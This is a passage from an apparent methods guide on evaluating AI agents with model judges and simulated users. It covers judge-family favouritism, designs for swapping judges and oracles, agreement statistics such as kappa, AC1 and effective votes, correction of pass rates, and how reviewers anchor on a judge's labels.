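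The sample is also a problem. Under the Qwen judge, this agent's gain in expert depth was about 0.96 points on the full benchmark but 0.35 on the 200 pairs. Ji and colleagues claim only that the check confirms the direction of the effects, and a gap this large would hardly support a stronger claim. A check on a subset should first reproduce the original result with the original judge. The subset in *ProactBench* does so, with GPT-5.5 scoring 50.0 on the hardest type of turn in the full data and 52.9 in the subset.

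### Adding unrelated agents

If the new judge also regrades an unrelated agent, the single swap becomes a two-by-two design, with two judges and two agents. Any difference in the judges' overall severity then cancels, as it did for the project summaries. The new judge should come from a third family, so that its own favouritism doesn't add to the result.

The Gemini judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* can serve as such a neutral reference, because none of the ten regraded agents is a Gemini model.

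| Agent | Gemini judge | Qwen judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen agents (average) | 28.4 | 35.1 | +6.8 |
| GLM 4.6V | 24.2 | 24.2 | 0.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 50.4 | 51.1 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.4 | 47.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

The Qwen judge adds 6.8 points for Qwen agents and an average of 1.3 for the others, a family effect of 5.5 points. Grading noise is too small to explain this difference. When Ma and colleagues had their main judge grade the same runs three times, the standard deviation of an agent's overall score was less than 1 point.

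Ordinary leniency doesn't explain it either. According to the human labels, the Qwen judge passes about 9 more of every 100 good runs than the Gemini judge does, and about 2 more of every 100 bad ones. Switching to the Qwen judge should therefore add about 5 points for an agent that succeeds 45% of the time and about 4 points for one that succeeds 30% of the time. The Qwen agents are weaker on average, so leniency alone should have helped them slightly less than the others. These error rates come from only 100 runs, and they fit the result for Opus, which gained 5 points, but not for Kimi or GPT-5.4, which gained less than 1.

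The size of the family effect depends on the reference judge. If the Claude judge is the reference and the two Claude agents are excluded, the Qwen judge scores Qwen agents 9.8 points higher than the Claude judge does, and the other agents 6.8 points higher. The family effect is then about 3 points instead of 5.5. The direction is the same, but a single neutral judge is evidently not enough to establish the size.

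*ProactBench* comes closer to a full crossing of agents and judges. Harfi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 grade the same stored replies by seven models. Three of the seven share a family with one of the judges, and the other four are unrelated to any judge. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows how far each related model scored above the average of the four unrelated models.

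| Agent | GPT judge | Claude judge | Kimi judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.1 | 2.3 | 6.0 |

Each agent's lead is largest under the judge from its own family, where it is 5 to 8 points above its average lead under the other two judges. If a judge's family made no difference, all three agents would show this pattern about one time in 27. The intervals on the underlying scores are about 6 or 7 points either way, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable. The Claude and Kimi judges graded their own replies, so their favouritism is self-preference. Only the GPT result, in which GPT-5.4 graded GPT-5.5, measures favouritism towards a different model from the same family.

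The swap changed the benchmark's overall winner from GPT-5.5 under the GPT judge to Qwen3.5-397B under both outside judges. Harfi and colleagues instead make the narrower claim that GPT-5.5 is best at the hardest type of turn, where the user says the task is finished and the model still has to add something useful.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 | Runner-up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
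| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 27.5 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5 still leads under the outside judges, but by much less. The runner-up's score barely changes, so the outside judges are not just stricter with everyone. Harfi and colleagues call the pattern consistent with "mild stylistic self-affinity", although the lead shrinks by two-thirds under one outside judge and by four-fifths under the other.

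### Why an oracle swap needs new runs

The agent's work depends on the oracle's answers, so swapping the oracle means running the agent again rather than reusing stored outputs. In a new run, the agent may take a different path by chance, even if the new oracle gives much the same answers.

For each task, let the difference be the agent's average score with the new oracle minus its average score with the old one, with *k* runs for each. The variance of that difference is

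$$\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}$$

where τ² is how much the effect of the swap varies from task to task and σ² is how much the agent's score varies between runs of the same task. Suppose the agent passes each task half the time and the two oracles are equally good. Then τ² is 0 and σ² is 0.25, and with one run per oracle the differences have a standard deviation of 0.71. On 51 tasks, the 95% interval for the average shift is about ±19 points. Five runs with each oracle reduce it to about ±9.

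This is an extreme case, since real agents pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. When Ma and colleagues ran all 258 tasks three times, the overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true figures could be several times larger. Repeats reduce only the second term of the formula. If an oracle matters a lot on some tasks and not at all on others, a more precise average requires more tasks.

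Researchers often call repeated runs "seeds", after the number that starts a program's random choices. Using the same seed with both oracles doesn't match the two runs, because the conversations diverge as soon as the oracles give different replies. The evaluator should also rerun the original oracle alongside the new one, because a change in an online model since the first run could otherwise look like an effect of the swap.

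*MM-ToolSandBox*, *ProactBench* and the persona study all use a simulated user, but none of them swaps the model that plays the user. Ma and colleagues removed the runs in which a judge found that the simulated user had misbehaved, and Opus still came first. This shows that the user's misbehavior doesn't explain the result, but it doesn't test for an oracle-family effect, because a GPT user that gave a GPT agent slightly clearer answers would not be misbehaving.

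Cost is one reason to avoid new runs. Harfi and colleagues estimate that scoring 16 models on the stored conversations costs $300 to $500 in API fees, and that regenerating the conversations costs $80 to $120. An evaluator who swaps the oracle would have to pay for both.

They did recreate 20 stored conversations to test a related worry, using GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the assistant's earlier replies. On average, two OpenAI models then gained 11.6 points, three Gemini models 6.8 and six unrelated models 6.3. Two models are too few to establish an advantage for OpenAI models, since the changes for the unrelated models ranged from −1.9 to +13.5 points.

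### Crossing agent, oracle and judge

Swapping the oracle and the judge separately can miss an effect that appears only when both are related to the agent, as in the earlier example of an oracle that confirms the agent's existing errors.

| | Related judge | Outside judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside oracle | 78.5 | 69.5 | 9.0 |
| Related oracle | 84.0 | 69.5 | 14.5 |

With the outside judge, swapping the oracle makes no difference, and the result is 69.5% both times. With the related oracle, swapping the judge shows a gap of 14.5 points, but it takes all four combinations of oracle and judge to see that 5.5 of those points depend on the oracle.

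These figures all belong to one agent, so a difference in how the two judges react to a particular oracle's style could produce the same 5.5 points. A second, unrelated agent controls for this. Let *S*(*c*, *o*, *j*) be the score of agent *c* with oracle *o* and judge *j*. X is the family under suspicion, U an unrelated agent, and N an outside model in the role of oracle or judge. The judge's favour towards agent X with a given oracle is

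$$E(o) = [S(X,o,X) - S(X,o,N)] - [S(U,o,X) - S(U,o,N)]$$

and the extra favour that depends on a related oracle is *E*(X) − *E*(N). If both judges treat agent U alike, the example gives 14.5 − 9 = 5.5 points.

The outside oracle and judge should not be related to agent U. Otherwise agent U would also have a combination in which all three roles are related, and the subtraction would cancel part or all of the effect. If the experiment had only two families and the effect were equal in both, it would cancel completely, so a third family is necessary.

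The design has eight cells but needs only four sets of runs, because both judges can grade the same outputs. With 51 tasks and five repeats, this takes 1,020 runs and 2,040 gradings. Using three families in every role would require 2,295 runs and 6,885 gradings. Harfi and colleagues ruled out pairing every model that writes the conversations with every model under test, because the number of reruns grows with the square of the number of models.

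An evaluator with a small budget should first do a judge swap on all the agents, since their outputs already exist. The next step is to run one related and one unrelated agent with each of two oracles, and to score the results with a script or an outside judge so that a related judge doesn't distort the measured oracle-family effect. The eight-cell design is worth its cost mainly when both checks are inconclusive or when the judge reads the oracle's replies.

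### How many tasks a check needs

A check that finds no significant change has not shown that there is no effect. Suppose an outside judge regrades one agent's work on 51 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The average change is zero, and the changes on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.30. The half-width of the 95% interval is

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{51}} \approx 0.08$$

The data are therefore compatible with a shift of up to 8 points in either direction, which is larger than the 6-point lead the check was meant to test.

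An equivalence margin is the largest shift at which the claim would still hold. For a 6-point lead, an evaluator might choose 3 points. The check succeeds only if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points. Setting the margin before the run matters because an evaluator who has found a 5-point shift can easily persuade themselves that it is tolerable.

Narrowing the interval to ±3 points takes

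$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.30}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

tasks, and even that is a minimum. With an interval exactly as wide as the margin, any observed shift other than zero would push one end past the limit. For an 80% chance of success when the true shift is zero, the check needs about 1,050 tasks. With a margin of 5 points, about 380 are enough. A family effect compares the shifts of two agents, which roughly doubles these numbers if the shifts vary independently.

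By this standard, the published checks are small. Ding and colleagues regraded 28 questions about project summaries. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval for a single agent's shift would be ±11 points. The questions come from only five projects, and questions about the same project share a history, so they are not 28 independent observations. In their main analysis, Ding and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole projects instead of questions. They are justified in saying they found no sign of favouritism, but their data couldn't show that there is none.

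The surviving claim in *ProactBench* has the same weakness. The subset contains only about 50 of the hardest turns for each model, so GPT-5.5's 5-point lead under the Kimi judge could easily be due to chance. Even the 8.2-point lead under the Claude judge is borderline. A reply can score only 0, 0.5 or 1, so the differences between two models probably vary by more than the 0.30 in the example. Both outside judges rank GPT-5.5 first, but they graded the same replies, so their results aren't two independent tests.

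### Why a stable ranking is weak evidence

Researchers often summarise a check with the rank correlation between the original order of the agents and the new one. With few agents, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. Three agents have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in six.

Four agents have 24 possible orders. One matches the original exactly, and three others only swap two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.80. A random order therefore has a 4 in 24 chance of reaching 0.80 or better, again one in six. Ma and colleagues used four agents to compare task writers and found a correlation of exactly 0.80.

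Seven agents are better than fewer, but still not many. In *ProactBench*, the correlation between the GPT and Kimi judges' overall rankings is 0.64, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.96. The paper's summary says the swaps "preserve the rankings", although the top-ranked agent changed under both outside judges.

A high correlation between judges can also hide a family effect. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the three judges' rankings correlate at 0.95 to 0.99, mostly because the agents' success rates vary so widely, from 12 to 49% under the main judge. But GPT-5.4 scores 6.9 points higher than a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model under the Gemini judge and 0.1 points lower under the Qwen judge, so which of the two looks better depends on the judge.

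A report on a check should therefore give each agent's score under each judge or oracle, as Ma and colleagues did for the judges. Recalculating the Qwen effect from their table with a second reference judge reduced it by almost half. Readers also need the margin, the number of tasks and repeats, the exact model versions and a list of the roles the evaluator did not swap.

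## Reporting agreement between judges

Two judges can each pass 70 of 100 letters and still disagree about 60 of them, if each passes 30 that the other fails. Researchers who compare judges therefore often report how many outputs received the same label. They may call the result "inter-judge agreement" or "judge reliability", but both terms are used for four different comparisons.

### Four comparisons with similar names

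Repeat agreement is how often several calls to the same judge model give the same label. It measures how much of a verdict is due to chance. A judge that passes everything has perfect repeat agreement, so a high figure doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), the judge checks each requirement several times and the majority verdict counts. Variation between calls also helps locate requirements the judge scores inconsistently. Voting removes random errors but reinforces persistent ones. If a judge wrongly passes a particular letter in 80% of calls, a majority of five calls will pass it 94% of the time.

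Agreement within a family is agreement between different models from that family, such as two Llama judges. It shows whether the verdict depends on the judge's size or version. It can't reveal a judge-family effect, since two judges that both favour Llama agents will agree on the inflated verdicts.

Measuring agreement between judges from different families can reveal a judge-family effect. Low agreement means at least one judge is often wrong, though the figure doesn't show which. Both judges may still be making the same errors even when agreement is high.

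Agreement with humans comes closest to measuring a judge's accuracy, but its usefulness is limited by how much the humans agree with each other. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a judge sort users' messages into nine categories. (In that paper, an "oracle" is an authority that people consult on personal questions.) Two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67, and each agreed with the judge at just over 0.65. The judge is about as good a stand-in as a second expert, but the experts' labels are too uncertain to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one.

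Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, report two of the four comparisons side by side. Their benchmark grades agents on professional tasks against a checklist of requirements. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 graded the work of Claude Opus 4.8 twice and a human graded it once, which gave 941 decisions to compare.

| Comparison | Decisions that differ | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second run of the judge | 3.29% | 0.907 (0.872 to 0.939) |
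| First run and human | 3.61% | 0.901 (0.862 to 0.935) |
| Second run and human | 3.40% | 0.905 (0.871 to 0.935) |

The human seems to disagree with the judge about as often as two runs of the judge disagree with each other. The percentages correspond to 31 disagreements between the two runs, and 34 and 32 between the human and each run, or 97 in total. A decision where one of the three labels differs from the other two is counted twice, so about 48 decisions were contested. The two runs differed on 31 of these, and agreed with each other but not with the human on the other 17 or so. About half of the judge's disagreements with the human are therefore random, and the other half would probably recur however many times the judge was run.

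### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two judges check 100 letters for invented facts. Each flags five, with only one in common. They still agree on 92 of the 100 letters, because neither judge flagged 91 of them.

| | Judge B flags | Judge B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 1 | 4 |
| Judge A does not flag | 4 | 91 |

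The judges agree on 92 letters, but 91 of these are letters that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach if they used the labels at the same rates but independently of each other:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>Ak</sub>* and *p<sub>Bk</sub>* are the shares of outputs that judges A and B label *k*. In the example, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. If each judge had flagged half of the letters, *p<sub>e</sub>* would be 0.5 and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

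The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since a letter flagged by one judge has only a one-in-five chance of being flagged by the other. But one more shared flag would raise kappa to 0.37, and one fewer would lower it to −0.05. Because a single label can change the value this much when labels are rare, kappa is almost uninformative in such cases without an interval.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. If *n* judges label each of *N* outputs, and *n<sub>ik</sub>* of them give output *i* the label *k*, then

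$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N\,n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1), \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - \sum_k p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

where *P̄* is the share of pairs of judges that agree, averaged over the outputs, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of all labels that are *k*.

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead. It is 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>*/*D<sub>e</sub>*, where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be computed when some labels are missing, and on a rating scale it can treat 2 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5. For the 100 letters, alpha is also 0.16.

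Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where *q* is the number of labels and π<sub>k</sub> is the average share of outputs that the two judges give label *k*. In the example this is 0.095 instead of 0.905, and AC1 is 0.91. With evenly split labels, AC1 and kappa are both 0.84.

For the same 100 letters, kappa is 0.16 and AC1 is 0.91. Kappa is low because the judges rarely flag the same letters, while AC1 is high because they agree about most of the batch. Kappa is more relevant for evaluations of rare failures. An author who chooses the statistic after seeing the results can make the agreement look good or bad, so a report should include the four counts so that readers can calculate either statistic.

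Kappa also depends on how researchers draw the sample. Cheng and colleagues validated their judge on up to 30 messages per category, which spreads the labels fairly evenly. In one of their data sets of real conversations, 82% of messages fell into the "none of these" category, so a judge with the same error rates could have a quite different kappa there.

### Agreement without accuracy

Disagreement between two judges sets a minimum for their errors. If they differ on 8% of pass-or-fail verdicts, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 8%. The total can be higher, because both judges can be wrong when they agree.

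Suppose half of the outputs in a set deserve to pass, and two judges each grade 90% of the set correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.64. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on all of them, with a kappa of 1. The second pair is the worse panel despite its higher agreement, because comparing the two judges' verdicts never reveals an error.

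*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) uses a benchmark that tests whether an agent's memory can delete or replace stored facts on command. The judges decide whether each test case is well formed; they don't grade the memory systems. Qwen2.5-72B's verdict determined which model-written cases entered the benchmark. Ten people labelled 100 cases for comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 matched their majority label on 99, Qwen on 79 and DeepSeek-V3 on 58.

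Qwen and DeepSeek come from different developers and disagreed on 27 cases, but they also made many of the same errors. Qwen made 21 errors and DeepSeek made 42, for a total of 63. The disagreements account for 27 of these, and the other 36 come from 18 cases that both judges got wrong. DeepSeek therefore shared 18 of Qwen's 21 errors, twice as many as independent judges would share on average. Yang also reports that all three judges agreed on 55 cases. Together, these figures imply that a majority vote among the three would match the humans on only 81 cases, 18 fewer than Claude alone.

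Qwen's 79% also shows the problem with rare labels. The ten annotators had a raw agreement of 99.1% and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.958. If 99.1% is the *P̄* in Fleiss's formula, they rejected about 12 of the 100 cases. Qwen accepted 12 cases that they rejected, so it probably identified none of the bad ones, and its kappa with the majority would be about −0.1. This is partly because the sample included 54 model-written cases that Qwen had already accepted, which left out any that Qwen had rightly rejected.

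At least 12 of the 21 published errors were cases that the judge, Qwen, accepted and the humans would have rejected. This contradicts Yang's description of the judge as a conservative filter whose mistakes make the benchmark smaller but don't contaminate it. Ten of these cases belong to one category, in which the rules for replacing half of a compound fact are ambiguous. The annotators' high kappa shows only that they agree about which cases are good and which are bad. It isn't evidence that the cases are of high quality, though Yang cites it as such.

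### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much a panel's verdicts overlap. Nine judges from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counts as correct.

For each judge, Kohli made a list of 1,000 ones and zeros, with a one for every error, and calculated the correlation between each pair of lists. For yes-or-no data this correlation is called phi. The average over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys then converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

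$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

The 95% interval is 2.07 to 2.31. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes.

Kohli uses phi because kappa also depends on how common each label is. Another reason to look at errors instead of labels is that judges can evidently disagree a good deal and still make strongly correlated errors. Krippendorff's alpha for the nine judges' labels was only 0.55, which most researchers would consider poor agreement.

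The overlap in the judges' errors greatly reduces the panel's accuracy. The real panel reached 72.0%, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs of sentences, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli repeated the experiment on two similar data sets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

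| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main experiment) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

An evaluator needs correct answers to identify the best judge, so the last column isn't an alternative to a panel when there are no labels. But it does mean a small labelled sample may be more useful than several extra judges.

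Choosing judges from different families did not remove the correlation between them. The average correlation was 0.436 for the two same-family pairs and 0.389 for the cross-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent votes, while the average panel of seven was worth 2.09. On RewardBench, the gap between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.109.

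Some of the judges' shared errors come from ambiguous questions. On the 51 sentence pairs that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Kohli attributes only 7 to 14% of the gap between real and simulated accuracy in the main experiment to shared difficulty, but Kohli's comparison with human labels suggests a larger role. Ten human labels, drawn independently from the answers to each question, were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Because the draws were independent, only the ambiguity of the questions could have caused that reduction, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlation on the same three data sets was 0.33 to 0.39. By this rough measure, ambiguity accounts for between a fifth and half of the models' correlation, and the rest comes from errors that people do not share.

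All four tasks have short, fixed answers. The number of effective votes might differ for judges that read an agent's code or a long conversation, so an evaluator would have to measure it on the task in question.

### What published figures leave out

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models with a search tool recognise questions that have no answer. The three judges were two Llama 4 models and GPT-4o-mini. They agreed on 89.4% of verdicts about whether an answer was correct and 92.3% of verdicts about whether the model had declined to answer. Each figure averages one same-family pair and two cross-family pairs, so it doesn't measure cross-family agreement alone.

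The two percentages are raw agreement, but correcting for chance changes little here. GPT-4o-mini, whose responses the judges graded, declined about half of the unanswerable questions. The judges would therefore agree by chance about 50% of the time on whether it had declined, so 92.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.85. Readers can calculate this kappa only because the paper gives the share of declined questions elsewhere.

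The more serious gap is that GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses in this comparison and is also the study's default judge. A human who checked 100 of its responses agreed with the default judge on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge marked the model as having declined and the human did not. Xie and colleagues argue that this tendency does not favour any particular model. A split of 10 to 6 could easily be chance, but responses from a single model can't show whether the judge treats other models the same way.

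*SkillForgeBench* reports kappas with intervals calculated by resampling whole tasks. It also includes a judge swap, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 regraded three agents on the same 50 tasks. The agents' order stayed the same on all six measures, which Li, Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that their grading rules are robust. But the share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 met every requirement for the finished work fell from 52% to 30%, while the human's figure was 54%. The paper gives no kappa between the two judges, although this comparison shows the largest differences.

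A low rate of disagreement on single requirements can lead to a much higher rate on whole tasks. If two judges disagree on 3.5% of requirements and each task has eight, they will disagree on at least one requirement in about a quarter of tasks, assuming the disagreements are independent. When the published score counts only tasks that meet every requirement, a report should also give the agreement on whole tasks.

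The swap shows no sign that the Claude judge favoured Opus, which lost more points on this measure than the two unrelated agents.

*User as Code* (Li, 2026), which compares memory systems for personal assistants, reports agreement between judges for each system separately. Claude Opus 4.7 regraded all 7,700 answers. The ranking stayed the same, and kappa was at least 0.74 for every system. The minimum across systems is more informative than one pooled figure, which could be high even if the judges disagreed on one of the systems.

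Kappa still doesn't measure the direction of the disagreements. On one benchmark, Li's own system answered 78.8% of questions correctly and the best rival memory system 72.7%. At an accuracy of 78.8%, a kappa of 0.74 means the judges differ on about 9% of the answers. Switching judges would hardly change the score if those differences cancel out, but would change it by more than the 6-point lead if they all go one way. The score under each judge would show how far they cancel out.

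### Correcting a pass rate

Correcting a score takes two error rates that kappa combines into one number. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of correct work that the judge passes, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of wrong work that it rejects. If π is the agent's true pass rate, the earlier formula for a judge's score becomes

$$p = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

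Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In the earlier example of circularity, an agent was right on 70% of tasks. An outside judge scored it at 69.5% and a related judge at 78.5%. Both judges had a sensitivity of 0.95. The outside judge's specificity was 0.90, while the related judge's was 0.90 for unrelated agents but 0.60 for this agent. The next table shows the agent's score corrected with different values for specificity.

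| Judge | Reported score | Specificity used | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 69.5% | 0.90, measured on this agent | 70.0% |
| Related | 78.5% | 0.60, measured on this agent | 70.0% |
| Related | 78.5% | 0.90, measured on unrelated agents | 80.6% |
| Related | 78.5% | 0.75, average of the two | 76.4% |

The correction recovers the true 70% from both judges' scores, but for the related judge it needs error rates measured on the related agent. With the wrong rates, the corrected scores can exaggerate the family effect more than the raw scores do. The related judge gave a score of 73.8% to an unrelated agent that was right on 75% of tasks. This put the related agent 4.8 points ahead, although it was the worse of the two. Correcting both agents' scores with a specificity of 0.90 widens that lead to 5.6 points. Using the average specificity of 0.75 lowers the unrelated agent's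 score to 69.6% and widens the lead to 6.8 points.

Measuring both of a judge's error rates requires checking a sample of work it passed as well as work it failed. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) has people check the errors that judges point out in agents' work. Its three annotators agreed well on the 15 runs they all labelled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, and they confirmed the location of about 88% of the best judge's flags. But they labelled only steps that a judge had flagged. The results therefore show how often a flag is right but not how many errors the judge missed, so they can't be used to correct a pass rate.

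The corrected score is also less certain than the reported one. If the judge grades *N* outputs, and humans separately label *n*<sub>1</sub> correct and *n*<sub>0</sub> wrong outputs to measure the error rates, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\pi^2\,Se(1-Se)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{n_0}\right]$$

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs and humans label 100 more from the same agent, of which 70 are correct and 30 wrong. The 95% interval is about ±7 points for the outside judge and ±12 for the related one, while the 100 human labels alone would give ±9. In this calculation, the related judge makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone, mainly because its specificity of 0.60 is measured on only 30 wrong outputs. As *Se* + *Sp* approaches 1, the judge passes correct and wrong outputs at nearly the same rate, and the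 correction stops giving a useful estimate.

Better methods combine the human labels and the judge's verdicts so that a poor judge doesn't make the results worse, but they can't improve the judge itself. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

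### What a report should contain

For the library benchmark, a report on a Claude judge and a GPT judge would need the following items, in addition to the scores, model versions and sample sizes that any judge swap should give:

1. A statement of whether each agreement figure compares repeated calls, models from one family, models from different families, or a model with people.
2. The full table of counts for each pair of judges, separately for each agent, so that readers can see the direction of the disagreements.
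3. One chance-corrected statistic, chosen before the grading, with an interval that treats each task as a unit if a task produces several labels.
4. Agreement on the published score as well as on its parts, such as whole letters as well as single requirements.
5. The way the evaluator chose the outputs that humans labelled, the number of people who labelled each one, and how well those people agreed.
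6. The number of ties, unclear cases and unreadable verdicts, and how each entered the calculation. Kohli's judges returned unreadable verdicts in under 0.1% of cases, and a fixed rule replaced them with effectively random labels. Counting unclear cases as agreement would raise every figure.
7. For a panel, the correlation between the judges' errors, the number of effective votes, and the accuracy of the best single judge on the labelled sample.
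8. The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent family, with the number of correct and wrong outputs behind them, and the pass rate before and after correction.

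## Reporting how often humans override the judge

A person can check a judge by reading its labels and changing any that look wrong, which takes less work than measuring the judge's error rates. The human override rate is the share of reviewed labels that the reviewer changes. *Ambig-DS*, for example, reports a rate of 5.9%. A low rate can mean that the judge made few mistakes or that the reviewer missed many.

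### Overrides, errors and disagreements

Suppose a judge gets a share *e* of its labels wrong. A reviewer changes a share *d* of the wrong labels and, by mistake, a share *c* of the correct ones. The override rate is then

$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,c$$

If the judge is wrong on 12% of labels and the reviewer corrects half of those and changes nothing else, the override rate is 0.12 × 0.5 = 6%. Readers who mistake this for the judge's error rate will think the judge is wrong half as often as it is. The other 6% of labels are still wrong in the published scores. A judge that is wrong on 30% of labels would also have an override rate of 6% if its reviewer corrected only one error in five.

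A blind annotator labels the same outputs without seeing the judge's labels. If the annotator gets 5% of pass-or-fail labels wrong, independently of the judge, they will disagree with the judge on 0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 15.8% of outputs. This exceeds the judge's 12% error rate because it includes the annotator's mistakes. The published figure for the same judge could therefore be 6% or 16%, depending on whether the human saw its labels.

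*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use online tools, reports how often a model overrides a program, rather than how often a human overrides a model. The program checks whether the agent achieved each required effect. An optional judge can override a failed check if the agent achieved the same effect with a different tool, but it cannot overturn a pass. Claude, Gemma, Llama and Mistral judges reviewed the same 4,500 failed checks and overrode between 4.93% and 5.71% of them. The rate varied more by task type, from 1.8% to 9.8%, than by judge family. All the benchmark's published scores were produced with the judge switched off.

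Human reviewers reversed the program's failures much more often than the judges did. In 975 reviews of one agent's results, they would have passed 230 of the 461 that the program failed. The comparison is loose, because the people assessed whole results while the judges assessed single checks and were told to say no when in doubt. Still, the judges' 5% is not evidence that the program rarely fails good work.

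### Why reviewers who see the label change too few

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and may trust a machine's answer too readily (automation bias). Accepting a label also usually takes less effort than changing it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, they chose 81 to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions, and so rejected 13 to 19%.

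The model scored higher against the reviewed labels. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A Llama model's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Labels from reviewers who have seen a judge's suggestions favour that judge, so they are a poor standard for comparing judges from different families. But these themes are subjective, and some suggestions may have helped reviewers notice things that the blind annotators had overlooked.

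A model's labels can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to interview paragraphs. Each expert worked on one interview with GPT-4's labels and on another without them. The average kappa between expert and model was 0.44 without the labels and 0.72 with them, and kappa was higher with the labels for all four interviews.

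*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among professional assessors who grade search results for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In two conditions, GPT-4o first removed the passages it considered irrelevant, and the assessors graded the rest. They saw GPT-4o's grades in only one of these conditions. For each search topic, the study ranked search systems by the assessors' grades and by GPT-4o's grades. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 when the assessors saw GPT-4o's grades and 0.62 when they did not. The two conditions used different topics, which may explain part of the gap.

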